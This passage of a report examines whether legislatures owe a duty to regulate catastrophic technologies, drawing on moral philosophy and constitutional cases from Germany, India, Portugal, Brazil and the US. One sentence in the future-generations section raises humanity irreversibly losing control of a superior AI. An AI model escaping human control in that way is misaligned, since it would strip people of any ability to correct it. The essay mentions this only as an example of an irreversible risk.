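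This deals well with people who get nothing. It is less helpful when an activity benefits everyone but is needlessly risky. Passengers may be much better off with a careless airline than with none, but they still have a right to complain about its maintenance.

A third view is that people have a right to reasonable care. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a low probability of harm doesn't weaken the complaint of the person who gets hurt, but does affect how much care others must take beforehand. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road has taken reasonable care, even if a child runs out and is hit. The makers of the technology fail to take reasonable care if they skip tests that would remove 80% of the risk for $1 billion a year.

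It is harder to explain why the tests are reasonable without adding up everyone's small interests. Suppose the technology endangered only 1,000 people, each at the same 1 in 100,000 risk. The tests would then prevent one death every 125 years, and nobody would think it reasonable to spend $1 billion a year on them. So whether one person has a right to the tests seems to depend on how many other people are in danger.

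A defender of individual rights can fairly reply that a single person's gains and losses explain why the tests are reasonable when many people share the cost but not when few do. If 100 million people share it, each pays $10 a year for $80 worth of safety. If 1,000 people share it, each pays $1 million.

The reply depends on who pays. Suppose instead that 10,000 shareholders bear the whole cost and lose $100,000 each. Scanlon's method compares complaints one at a time, so a shareholder's loss of $100,000 outweighs another person's loss of $80 worth of safety. The legislature could avoid the problem by taxing everyone $10 and compensating the shareholders, though many people would find it outrageous to pay companies not to endanger them. It seems better to say that nobody has much of a complaint about losing a profit that came from putting other people's lives at risk. That sounds right for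 tests, but it relies on a judgment about who is entitled to what, not just a comparison of losses.

Even if people have a right to reasonable care, they hold it first against the companies, which create the risk. A right against the legislature needs an additional reason. Human rights treaties provide one. Without a treaty, one can return to the argument that the state stops people from breaking into the factory to protect themselves, and so has to act in their place.

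### People who aren't born yet

The disaster may come in sixty years. If three-quarters of the population are under sixty at that time, 750,000 of the million victims will have been born after today's legislators decided to do nothing.

It is reasonable to say that future people will have rights once they exist, but the decision whether to regulate may also determine who exists. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A law that delays a major technology changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations almost everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

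The British philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a community chooses a cheap energy policy that buries nuclear waste. Centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their lives were worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy. So the policy didn't make them worse off, and it is hard to say what they can complain about.

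One answer is that a person can be wronged without being made worse off. The philosopher James Woodward imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The airline violated his rights even though its refusal happened to save his life. Similarly, the people whom the radiation kills could say that the community had no right to leave poison under their homes, whatever else it did for them. Parfit doubted that this settles the matter, because the victims might be glad to be alive and willing to give up the right that the policy violated.

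Parfit also considered a principle that doesn't mention anyone's complaint. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Someone who thinks the community must avoid the worse outcome for this reason thinks it has an undirected duty.

The problem is smaller for the technology in the country of 100 million, because the danger returns every year. Everyone who dies in year sixty was alive or soon to be born in year fifty-nine, and the legislature could have saved them that year without affecting whether they were born. Even if today's legislators don't wrong these future victims, the legislators of that time will. The problem matters more when a choice can't be undone. Nuclear waste is one example, and Druzin and colleagues think AI could be another, since people who lose control of a superior intelligence might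 never regain it. If that happened in the next ten years, though, most of the victims would be people alive now, who can complain in the ordinary way.

In its press release, *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights explained that a state's legal obligations extend to people now alive within its jurisdiction. It added that future generations were likely to bear a growing burden from present failures, but it didn't say that they hold rights.

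### What a right to life leaves out

If each person has a right to reasonable precautions and can hold the legislature to it, the legislature has to require the tests. A duty without a right-holder would require the same law, so it is unnecessary. Those who doubt that a 1 in 100,000 risk gives anyone a complaint will still need another basis for the legislature's duty, as will those who think the duty to prevent a disaster in the distant future depends on something besides the victims' rights.

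The clearest gap in this reply concerns extinction. Suppose that, in a country of 100 million people, one technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 99 million of them, and another has the same chance of killing everyone. Each person's yearly risk of death is about 1 in 1,010 from the first and 1 in 1,000 from the second, so each person's complaint against the second is only about 1% stronger. Yet the second disaster would also end the country and everything its people had built, and prevent anyone from being born there in the future. The people who would never be born can't have their rights violated, because they will never exist.

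Under John Locke's law of nature, these cases differ greatly, because preserving society takes priority over preserving each member. Someone who agrees with Locke can say that the legislature has a much stronger duty to prevent the second disaster, but will find it hard to say who holds the right that corresponds to the extra part of that duty.

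## Constitutions that bind the legislature without giving individuals a claim

Several countries' constitutions impose duties to legislate that individuals cannot enforce. American state constitutions do this for schools and livestock, and Germany's and India's do so for much broader subjects. Portugal and Brazil let certain public bodies complain when the legislature fails to pass a required law.

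### Article 20a of the German Basic Law

Since 1994, Article 20a of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has required the state to protect "the natural foundations of life", partly for the sake of future generations. The state is to do so "by legislation", which gives the legislature the leading role. The legislature rejected repeated proposals for an individual right to environmental protection. It put the article outside the chapter on fundamental rights and left it off the list of provisions that individuals can invoke in a constitutional complaint, the procedure for asking the Federal Constitutional Court to protect their rights.

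The leading case on the article is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), usually called *Neubauer* after one of the complainants, the climate activist Luisa Neubauer. The others included German children and adolescents, 15 people from Bangladesh and Nepal, and two environmental associations. The complainants argued that the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019 was too weak. It required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030.

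The judges held that Article 20a binds the legislature but creates no "subjective rights", the German term for what this report calls claim-rights. Nobody can therefore bring a constitutional complaint based on Article 20a alone. The two associations tried to do so as "advocates of nature", and the judges rejected their complaints. The judges accepted that the duty would have more effect if people could sue over it, but the constitution does not provide for such suits.

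The judges also said that neither unborn people nor whole generations have subjective fundamental rights, and that the state's duty to protect them is "objective". In effect, this is an undirected duty to legislate. Someone who thinks that every duty has a matching right could still say that the German people as a body hold that right, but German law doesn't include it.

Courts might be able to review a legislature's compliance with a duty even when no individual can claim its performance. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Article 20a of the Basic Law is justiciable. It reasoned that politicians tend to respond slowly to long-term dangers because elections come every few years, and that the future generations who will suffer most have no say in current politics. The article is meant to counteract this, and it couldn't do so if the legislature alone decided what it required.

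Some public bodies can therefore start a case without having a right of their own. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, can ask the judges to review a law. Article 20a has also covered animals since 2002, and in 2010 the government of Rhineland-Palatinate used this procedure to win a challenge to national rules on cages for laying hens, because the ministry had not properly consulted the animal protection commission before making them. But the procedure reviews existing rules, so it is less useful when there are none.

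In *Neubauer* the judges examined the Climate Change Act under Article 20a and found no violation. The legislature had based the Act on the Paris Agreement's target of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and the judges treated this target as the legislature's own account of what Article 20a requires, rather than choosing a safe temperature themselves. They would hold the legislature to that target unless it openly adopted another, and it would have to justify a weaker one.

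An expert council had calculated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 and still do its part in a plan with a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The Act allowed it to emit nearly all of this by 2030. But the estimate was uncertain and the allowed emissions didn't quite exceed it, so the judges couldn't say that the legislature had gone too far.

This method lets judges review a vague duty without writing the policy, but it works badly when the legislature has set no target. In 2022 eleven young people complained that some German states had weak climate laws or none. Wilkens reports in *Bundesverfassungsgericht weist Beschwerden gegen Landesklimaschutzgesetze ab* that the judges declined to take up the complaints, partly because no law gave each state an emissions budget to measure it against.

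The judges also rejected the argument that Article 20a separately obliges the legislature to investigate the facts and give reasons, at least in a case like this one. On that reading, Article 20a is less demanding than the duty of care that Scott Bauries wants American judges to enforce. German constitutional law does contain something similar, however. The parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, advises in *Spielräume des Gesetzgebers bei der Ausgestaltung des Klimaschutzrechts* (2026) that lawmakers can rely on their usual freedom of judgment only if they have first established the relevant facts carefully.

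### How the complainants won

The complainants had two other arguments, both based on rights that individuals do hold.

One concerned the right to life, from which German judges derive the state's protective duty to shield life and other basic interests from harm by private parties. The judges let the individuals argue this even though climate change threatens everybody, because a complainant has to be affected herself but needn't be affected differently from everyone else. Tamlyn Hunt lost in Hawaii partly because he couldn't show that he was affected differently. But this kind of complaint is easier to bring in Germany than to win, because judges find a breach only when the state has done nothing, or when its measures are plainly unsuitable or fall far short. Germany had joined the Paris Agreement and passed the Act, so the judges found no breach. They left open whether Germany owes the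 same duty to people in Bangladesh and Nepal, and held that it would have fulfilled that duty anyway.

The Germans among the individual complainants won on the other argument, about freedom. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, so limiting warming to a given temperature means limiting the total amount a country can emit. On the expert council's figures, the amount Germany had left after 2030 would barely last another year. Article 20a would then require the state to restrict emissions drastically. That would mean restricting nearly every kind of freedom at once, because almost everything people do causes emissions, including driving, heating a house and making things.

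A generous allowance before 2030 therefore makes harsh laws after 2030 more likely, and nobody can undo the emissions. The judges concluded that the Act already affected the freedom of people who would be living under those later laws. The legislature had a duty to spread the burden fairly over time and had failed because it hadn't properly settled how emissions would fall after 2030. The judges unanimously gave it until 31 December 2022 to pass the missing provisions, and left the Act in force in the meantime.

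The Act had left the government to set the later limits, subject to the Bundestag's approval. The judges also held that the legislature must either set the amounts itself or lay down the main criteria, because approving a government regulation is no substitute for the public debate that goes with passing a statute. In Germany, then, the legislature can leave the details to a minister but must settle the essential questions itself.

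The complainants won on their own rights, but their case depended on Article 20a, which gives individuals no rights, because Article 20a would require the harsh laws they feared. The judges also held that any law that interferes with a fundamental right must be compatible with Article 20a. So a person who can bring a case on another ground can have the judges examine whether the legislature has done its duty under the article.

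The argument about freedom would give little support for regulating the technology in the country of 100 million people. A 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster this year doesn't make next year more dangerous, whereas this year's emissions use up next year's allowance. The argument would apply if people came to depend on the technology so heavily that a later legislature could control it only by severe measures, because waiting would then take away some of future citizens' freedom as well as put their lives at risk.

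### What followed in Germany

The judges published the order on 29 April 2021, and the legislature responded with an amended Act that came into force that August. Greipl and Hugo, in *Was ist vom "historischen" Klima-Beschluss geblieben?*, an article for the broadcaster ZDF, report that the Act required emissions cuts of 65% by 2030 and 88% by 2040, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The judges hadn't ordered a stricter target for 2030, so the Act went further than they required.

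The next government loosened the Act in 2024. Sectors such as transport and buildings no longer have their own binding targets, so good results in electricity can make up for poor ones in transport. In March 2026 the federal environment agency projected that, without further measures, Germany would narrowly miss its 2030 target and cut emissions by only about 80% by 2040.

Campaigners went back to court over the 2024 amendment. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/3856*, a parliamentary paper, lists three sets of complaints about it, and one campaign has gathered more than 50,000 complainants. One of these cases was still open in July 2026, when Rechtsanwälte Günther's *Schriftsatz GModG 20.7.2026* (2026) argued that a new heating law illustrates the effects of the weaker Act. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik*, the environmental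 group BUND announced another complaint in late November, against the heating law and the laws on gas power stations and carbon storage.

The order changed the text of the law very quickly, but it has been less successful at making later legislatures keep to the targets. Since 2021 the judges have dismissed several complaints that asked for specific measures, including a general speed limit on motorways.

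### India's directive principles

Part IV of India's constitution, which came into force in 1950, sets out "directive principles of state policy". One of them, Article 47, places improving public health among the state's "primary duties". Article 37 provides that no court may enforce these principles, but it also calls them fundamental in the governance of the country and makes it "the duty of the State to apply these principles in making laws".

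Nobody can start a case on a directive principle alone, and no court can order the legislature to carry one out. Judges do use the principles in other cases, for example to decide whether a law restricting people's freedom is reasonable. If India's parliament passed a law to control a dangerous technology, its lawyers could cite Article 47 to defend the law, but a citizen couldn't use the article to make parliament pass one.

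Some members of India's Constituent Assembly complained that the Directive Principles were only pious declarations. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, replied in 1948 that a government that ignored them might not have to answer in court but would certainly have to answer to the electorate.

The history of schooling suggests that he was too optimistic. Article 45 directed the state to endeavour to provide free and compulsory education for all children up to the age of 14 within ten years. When that period ended in 1960, millions of children were out of school, and voters didn't punish any government much for it. In 1993 the Supreme Court held in *Unni Krishnan v. State of Andhra Pradesh* that children up to 14 have a fundamental right to education. The judges based this on the right to life and used the directive principle to decide what the right included. Parliament added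 an express right to the constitution in 2002 and, 49 years after the original deadline, passed a law in 2009 to carry it out.

The duty seems to have mattered even before judges turned it into a right, since they drew the age limit from it and might not have found the right without it. But the fifty years should discourage anyone who hopes that legislators will act just because the constitution calls something their duty.

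### Portugal and Brazil

Article 283 of Portugal's constitution, which appears in the Portuguese Ombudsman's *Constitution of the Portuguese Republic (extracts)*, requires the Constitutional Court to review any failure to pass laws "needed to make constitutional rules executable" when certain public officers request it. Lawyers call such a failure an unconstitutional omission. The president of the republic and the ombudsman, an official who handles complaints against public bodies, can request a review. The presidents of the legislative assemblies of the Azores and Madeira can also do so if the failure infringes their region's rights. Ordinary citizens can't request a review themselves, but they can ask the ombudsman to do so.

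If the judges find an omission, they notify the legislature. They can't write the missing law, set a deadline or fine anybody.

In 1989, the Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint from the ombudsman about data protection (ruling 182/89). The constitution restricted access to computer files containing personal data, but left it to a statute to define that term. Parliament hadn't passed one, so the restriction couldn't work properly. The court found an unconstitutional omission, and parliament passed a data protection law in April 1991. In 2002 the court found another omission, because public employees lacked the unemployment protection that the constitution promises to workers. The legislature took more than five years to pass a general law to provide it.

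These cases differ from Article 20a because the constitution was meant to give individuals privacy and unemployment benefit. They show that a legal system can let somebody other than the right-holder call the legislature to account. Article 283 works best with a precise instruction. Judges can easily see whether parliament has defined personal data, but a general duty to keep people safe doesn't identify which law is missing, so the article would probably be much harder to apply to it.

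Brazil's 1988 constitution has a similar procedure and lets more people use it, including the president, state governors, the prosecutor general, the national bar council and any political party with a seat in Congress. Under Article 103, the Supreme Federal Court notifies the body that has failed to act, and can give an administrative body 30 days to do so. The constitution sets no deadline for Congress. Separately, an individual can seek a court order when a missing law prevents her from using a constitutional right.

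The Brazilian judges have gradually become bolder. A 1996 amendment said that states could create new municipalities only within a period set by a federal law, which Congress never passed. In 2007, in a case brought by the legislature of Mato Grosso, the judges found an omission and suggested that Congress correct it within 18 months. Instead, Congress amended the constitution in December 2008 to validate municipalities that states had already created. This solved the immediate problem but left the omission in place.

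In 2019 the same court considered a political party's complaint that Congress had never made homophobia a crime, although the constitution requires laws to punish discrimination. The judges agreed, and by eight votes to three they applied the existing statute against racism until Congress passed a law of its own. This was much more effective than a notification, but the judges had extended a criminal statute, which most lawyers think only a legislature should do. Judges would find it harder still to improvise a licensing system for a dangerous technology, since there may be no existing statute similar enough to extend.

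### Whether a duty needs a sanction

Nobody in these four countries can punish legislators for failing to pass a law. If Jeremy Bentham was right that there is no legal duty without a punishment, then Article 37 and the findings of the Portuguese judges are only advice.

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* that this confuses having an obligation with being likely to suffer. A man who hands his money to a gunman was obliged to do so, but nobody would say that he had an obligation to, so a threat isn't enough to create an obligation. It isn't necessary either. A man who dodges military service and has no chance of being caught, because he has fled the country or bribed the police, still had an obligation to serve. Hart added that a judge who punishes someone treats the breach of duty as the reason for the punishment, which makes little sense if the duty is just a forecast of punishment.

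One could reply that the law at least provides a punishment for draft dodgers, even if this one escapes, whereas it provides none for an idle legislature. This is a better objection, but it assumes that every legal duty needs an official with a duty to punish its breach. That official's duty would then need another official behind it, and so on. The series has to end somewhere, perhaps with the judges of the highest court. Either those judges have no legal duty to apply the law, which is very hard to believe, or some legal duties have no sanction.

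For Hart, a rule imposes an obligation when people insist on conformity to it, put serious pressure on those who break it, and think it important to social life. Whether a constitutional duty passes this test depends on how people in the country treat it, so a clause that everybody has forgotten would fail whatever its wording. Germany's Article 20a clearly passes, because judges, ministers and the parliament's own researchers all treat it as binding. India's directive principles are a weaker case, though politicians and judges criticise governments for neglecting them.

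In a later essay on Bentham, Hart suggested that someone has a legal obligation when legal rules allow others to demand the action from him. The person who demands it needn't be the one who benefits, as when a prosecutor demands that people pay their taxes or the Portuguese ombudsman demands that parliament pass a law. This account is less helpful when the constitution imposes a duty but doesn't authorise anyone to demand its performance.

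Hart thought that societies need sanctions mainly to assure people who would obey anyway that they won't lose out to those who wouldn't. Legislators face this problem, since a member who votes for a costly safety law may lose her seat to someone who promises to repeal it. She still has a duty without a sanction, but it is harder to perform.

### Holding a legislature to its duty without a right-holder

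Ambedkar relied on elections, the most powerful sanction most legislators face, but they are badly suited to rare disasters. In the country of 100 million, the chance of a disaster during a five-year term is about 0.5%, so legislators who ignore the danger will almost certainly face the voters before it arrives. The law that removes 90% of the risk costs each citizen $20 a year and gives her $90 worth of safety. She may notice the $20 in higher prices, but she can't see the disasters the law prevents.

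Voters sometimes punish neglect before a disaster reaches them. In March 2011, two weeks after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the Greens won control of the German state of Baden-Württemberg for the first time, and that summer the Bundestag voted to close the country's reactors by 2022. But it took an accident abroad to prompt these changes, and some people think closing the reactors was a mistake.

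Portugal's ombudsman can complain about a missing law without showing that anyone has been hurt or that the danger is particular to him, the requirements that defeated Hunt. The main weakness is independence, since parliament elects the ombudsman, by a two-thirds majority. A legislature can also eliminate an office that criticizes it. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008, and a few years later a new law folded the post into the general ombudsman's office.

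Public inquiries are good at establishing facts, but they usually come too late. The fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. Seven years later the inquiry reported that the government and the construction industry had failed for decades to act on what they knew about combustible cladding. Britain did better with in vitro fertilisation. In 1982, four years after the first birth by this method, it appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, whose report led to a 1990 law that set up a licensing authority. An inquiry like Warnock's does much of what a duty of care would require. But ministers appointed both inquiries, and a government that prefers not to know can decline to appoint one.

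The remaining method is a declaration, in which a court finds that the legislature has failed but orders nothing. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights. The statute stays in force, but Parliament has usually changed the law afterwards. Unlike Portugal's procedure, this doesn't help when there is no statute, because the Human Rights Act 1998 expressly excludes a failure to pass legislation from the acts it makes unlawful.

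When nobody can claim a duty, the legislature can always insist it has done enough. A court's declaration that it has not makes this harder to maintain, and after ruling 182/89 Portuguese legislators could no longer say it about data protection. But a declaration works only if legislators or their voters care what the judges think. Portugal's parliament took two years to respond in one case and more than five in the other. Germany's parliament, which had a deadline and a federal election due that September, took four months.

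## How grave a danger must be and how much the duty then requires

Anyone who thinks legislators have a general duty to keep people safe needs to explain how serious a danger must be before the duty applies, and what legislators must then do. No legislature could protect people from every imaginable danger, and the duty wouldn't bind lawmakers if they could decide for themselves which dangers count. German judges have worked on these questions since the 1970s, in cases about a nuclear reactor, an insulin factory and a particle collider.

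### What parliament had to decide about a reactor

In December 1972 German officials issued the first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. It was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An appeal court thought such a dangerous technology needed more specific rules from parliament, and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the existing Atomic Energy Act was enough.

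In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament must itself make the crucial decisions on matters that seriously affect people's basic rights. These include whether to allow nuclear power and the main conditions for licensing a reactor. The court found that parliament had settled both in the Atomic Energy Act. Parliament didn't have to vote separately on fast breeder reactors, because the one at Kalkar was only a prototype and any decision to use breeders on an industrial scale was more than a decade away.

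The Act allowed a licence only if the operator had taken every precaution that current science and technology required. The judges preferred this to fixed limits, because the standard rises as knowledge grows, whereas fixed limits would fall behind and make people less safe. A law that requires exactly three months of tests has this weakness. But a flexible standard leaves officials and judges to decide how much safety is enough, and makes it harder for citizens to tell whether anyone has broken the law.

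On the judges' reading, officials could license a reactor only if science and technology made serious harm practically impossible, and the worse the possible harm, the less likely it had to be. The judges didn't require complete certainty, because doubts beyond this threshold of "practical reason" come from the limits of human knowledge. Such doubts are unavoidable in a society that relies on technology, so all citizens have to put up with them. German lawyers call the remaining danger the residual risk.

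The standard of practical reason has no numerical threshold. In the country of 100 million people, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths is clearly too high to count as practically impossible. If the chance were 1 in a billion, the technology would kill one person every thousand years on average, and hardly anyone would object to calling that risk residual. The doctrine is much less helpful in the cases in between. It also covers two different kinds of danger, those that experts have measured and found to be tiny and those that nobody knows how to measure.

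### No statute, no factory

On 6 November 1989, the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse went much further with the idea that parliament must make the crucial decisions. Citizens had sued to stop the chemical company Hoechst from building a plant to make human insulin by genetic engineering. The Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked* reports that the judges ordered the company to stop work and said such plants could not operate until parliament specifically allowed gene technology.

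Requiring a law before a technology can be used gives its makers a reason to want one. Normally, companies can go ahead if a legislature does nothing, so they benefit from delay. Under the Hesse ruling they had to wait for parliament. According to TAB, the office that assesses technology for the German parliament, officials had drafted a gene technology law in the late 1970s and dropped it. After the ruling, and after two European directives in April 1990, parliament passed a statute that came into force on 1 July 1990. TAB remarks that such a long and controversial law had rarely passed so quickly.

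The ruling also supplies a remedy that other courts have lacked. An American judge who finds that a legislature has ignored a danger has no defective law to suspend. The Hesse judges suspended the dangerous activity instead, so they didn't have to order parliament to pass a law or decide how it should regulate gene technology.

Critics complained that the court had reversed a basic principle of liberal government. People are normally free to do whatever the law doesn't forbid, and a ban needs a justification. Some scholars welcomed the ruling because it meant society as a whole would decide whether to release a new technology. TAB reports that later courts and most scholars didn't follow the ruling, and says it treated all technological risks too much alike.

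Requiring a statute to authorize every new technology would be a terrible general rule. Almost everything new lacks a statute that mentions it, so a small group of legislators could keep a good medicine off the market by blocking a vote. An American company had sold human insulin since 1982, so the delay to Hoechst's insulin probably caused few deaths, but the next blocked product might be the only treatment for a disease. The rule is easier to defend if it covers only technologies that could kill very large numbers of people, though somebody would then have to decide which technologies those are.

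### A danger someone can explain

In 2008 a German woman living in Zurich asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make her government act against the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. She feared that it would create tiny black holes that would grow and destroy the Earth, perhaps within five years. Germany helps to run CERN, the organisation that owns the collider, and she wanted the government to press for lower energies until someone had shown empirically that she was wrong.

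The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to take up her complaint but set out when the state's duty to protect applies. The greater the potential harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If many people could die, the duty applies once officials can see the danger developing. A disaster on the scale she feared must be practically impossible. If experts discuss a catastrophe as a real possibility, or can't completely rule it out, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any part it plays in the activity.

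She lost, although these principles seem to favour her, because the judges also required a coherent warning. Someone who wants the state to act must address the arguments against their fear with reasonable expertise, and can't rely on assumptions that conflict with well-established science or on a chain of events that nobody could test independently. Most physicists thought any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without harming the planet. Her replies used ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

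The judges held that a person who fears a disaster must give a coherent account of it, however large the disaster would be. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by imagining a large enough disaster. They distinguished the case from Kalkar, where nobody doubted that plutonium was deadly and the dispute was about whether engineers could control it. The case of the country of 100 million is like Kalkar in this respect, because everyone accepts that the technology could kill a million people.

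This rule is sensible for lawsuits but would be a bad way to decide what to investigate. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis made colleagues at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The death rate among mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. His explanation conflicted with the medicine of the day, so he might have failed part of the German test, but his figures deserved an urgent inquiry. The judges said that the state must use the available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) had briefed members on the black hole warnings before the collider started.

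### The same collider in an American court

Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner had sued in Hawaii in March 2008 over the collider. They too feared black holes, along with two other ways it might destroy the Earth. They relied on a statute that requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" before going ahead.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because the United States had paid only $531 million of the collider's $5.84 billion cost and had no vote in running it. The judge held that the American role was therefore not a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. She also held that the European precautionary principle the plaintiffs cited wasn't part of American law, and said that people should take policy disagreements to the political process. The U.S. Court of Appeals for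 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for lack of standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It called the fear speculative and added that the destruction of the Earth would be "in no way attributable" to a missing environmental report.

The German and American plaintiffs all lost, but for different reasons. The German judges considered whether the warning made sense, so plaintiffs with a better warning could have won. Sancho and Wagner would have lost in the Hawaii trial court even if their physics had been correct.

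American courts sometimes consider how likely a harm is. In *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al* (2026), a case about hydrofluoric acid at refineries, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California asked for a "credible threat" that a probabilistic harm would materialise. He dismissed the suit but let the plaintiffs amend it, which suggests that even a hazard known to be deadly doesn't guarantee a hearing.

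### Too little protection

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975* (1975), which concerned abortion, held that the state must actively protect life as well as refrain from attacking it. In a later abortion case, the Federal Constitutional Court (1993) added a "prohibition on too little protection". Once a danger is serious enough to trigger the duty, lawmakers must weigh the competing interests and then provide protection that is appropriate and effective.

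German law already forbade the state to restrict people's freedom more than necessary. Together with the rule against too little protection, this leaves lawmakers a range. In the country of 100 million, a law that costs $2 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk gives too little protection. If the technology also produces cures, a ban probably goes too far, because the tests would remove most of the risk and leave most of the cures. The tests and the licensing system both fall within the range, so the legislature may choose either.

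In practice judges usually enforce the lower limit as leniently as they did in *Neubauer*.

The doctrine's history gives a reason to prefer that judges not enforce the duty strictly. In 1975 the judges used it to strike down a law that allowed abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. Two dissenting judges objected that the majority had turned a right that protects people from the state into a duty of the state to punish them. A supporter of safety laws who wants strict enforcement should expect it to produce some rulings she thinks are badly wrong.

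### Changing the law as knowledge changes

The Kalkar judges held that when new developments call an earlier decision into question, the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider it. While reasonable doubts remain, every branch of the state must try to recognise possible dangers early. If the responsible politicians later judge the danger probable, the legislature must act. Making the duty depend on their judgment weakens it a great deal, because politicians who refuse to see the danger can avoid having to respond to it.

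Later decisions mostly used these ideas to defend cautious laws. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, holding that lawmakers had a "particular duty of care" because scientists hadn't settled the long-term effects. The court's *Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016) largely upheld the faster nuclear phase-out that parliament chose after the Fukushima accident.

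The phase-out was controversial because nothing had changed at the German plants. Kersten (2012) recounts in *A Farewell to Residual Risk* that supporters of nuclear power thought a disaster in Japan was no evidence against Germany's safety record. The judges accepted that parliament could reconsider without new evidence about German reactors, though it owed some of the companies compensation. This seems right, because voters may become less willing to accept a risk even if the risk stays the same.

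### Precaution and expected value

People who want lawmakers to act before the evidence is complete often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under the weak version, scientific uncertainty alone isn't a good reason to delay. Under the strong version, nobody may go ahead with a possibly catastrophic activity until they have shown it is safe. The woman in Zurich wanted something close to the strong version.

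An alternative is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best total. Suppose experts in the country of 100 million disagree about whether the technology is dangerous at all. If it is, it has the usual 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. Its cures save 2,000 lives a year either way. Requiring tests would delay the cures, causing a one-time loss of 500 lives, but would remove 80% of any risk. The table shows how many lives each policy would save on average over ten years, compared with doing nothing.

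| Probability that the technology is dangerous | Tests | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7,500 saved | 10,000 lost |
| 10% | 300 saved | 19,000 lost |
| 1% | 420 lost | 19,900 lost |

The strong principle favours the ban in every row, although the ban leads to deaths in each one. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle like this is incoherent, because regulation also creates risks and the principle would forbid those too. The weak principle is more sensible but gives little guidance, because it rules out only one bad excuse for doing nothing and lawmakers must still compare the policies.

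An expected-value calculation gives a more precise answer. The tests cost $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over the decade, equivalent to 1,000 lives at $10 million each. The delay also causes 500 deaths, so the tests are worthwhile only if the probability that the technology is dangerous exceeds about 19%. Below that, lawmakers should probably pay for research first.

A defender of the strong principle could object to relying on averages, because a country can survive losing 2,000 people a year but might not recover from losing a million in an afternoon. This is a good reason to give large disasters extra weight. But expected value already favours drastic action when the stakes are high enough. If the disaster would kill all 100 million people, a ban would be better than doing nothing if the probability that the technology is dangerous exceeds 2%, and better than the tests if it exceeds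 about 10%.

Using expected value can also lead to the opposite error, giving far-fetched stories too much weight. In 2010 nearly 7 billion people were alive, so a 1 in a million chance that the collider would destroy the Earth would amount to almost 7,000 expected deaths. At $10 million each, that is a loss of nearly $70 billion, more than ten times what the collider cost to build. Dismissing the danger therefore requires a reason to think the chance is much smaller than 1 in a million, not just that it is small, and the cosmic rays provide one. The court's demand for a coherent warning deals with the same problem, since without it anyone could influence policy by inventing a large enough disaster.

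Official reassurance also has limits, because a safety argument can contain a mistake, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious error, readers should be much less confident of safety than that estimate implies. This adds to the case for legislatures to seek independent advice.

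### The democratic objection

Citizens dispute the numbers that all these calculations rely on. They also disagree about moral questions, such as whether killing someone is worse than failing to save her. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights, and need to act together anyway. He thinks majority voting is a respectful way to decide what to do together because it gives each person's view equal weight.

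On this view, a legislature that decides not to regulate has used its authority just as much as one that passes a law. Suppose the assembly debates the tests and rejects them by 270 votes to 230. Its vote establishes a rule that companies may sell the technology untested. If a member of the minority says the assembly has broken its duty, she seems to mean only that her side should have won.

This is a powerful objection to letting judges enforce the duty. It is weaker as an argument that no duty exists, because Waldron thinks there can be correct answers about rights and that the majority can get them wrong, even if nobody has the standing to impose their own answer on everyone else. The 270 may have made a terrible mistake, and the minority can say so without claiming a right to overrule them.

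The objection also depends on who wins the vote and who bears the risk. In a 2006 article against judicial review, Waldron takes the worry about a tyrannical majority more seriously when the people who lose a vote are also the people whose rights are at stake. If the 60 million people who use the technology outvote the 40 million who don't, the nonusers will suffer 400 expected deaths a year for the users' benefit. Children, foreigners and people not yet born may also die, and they cannot vote.

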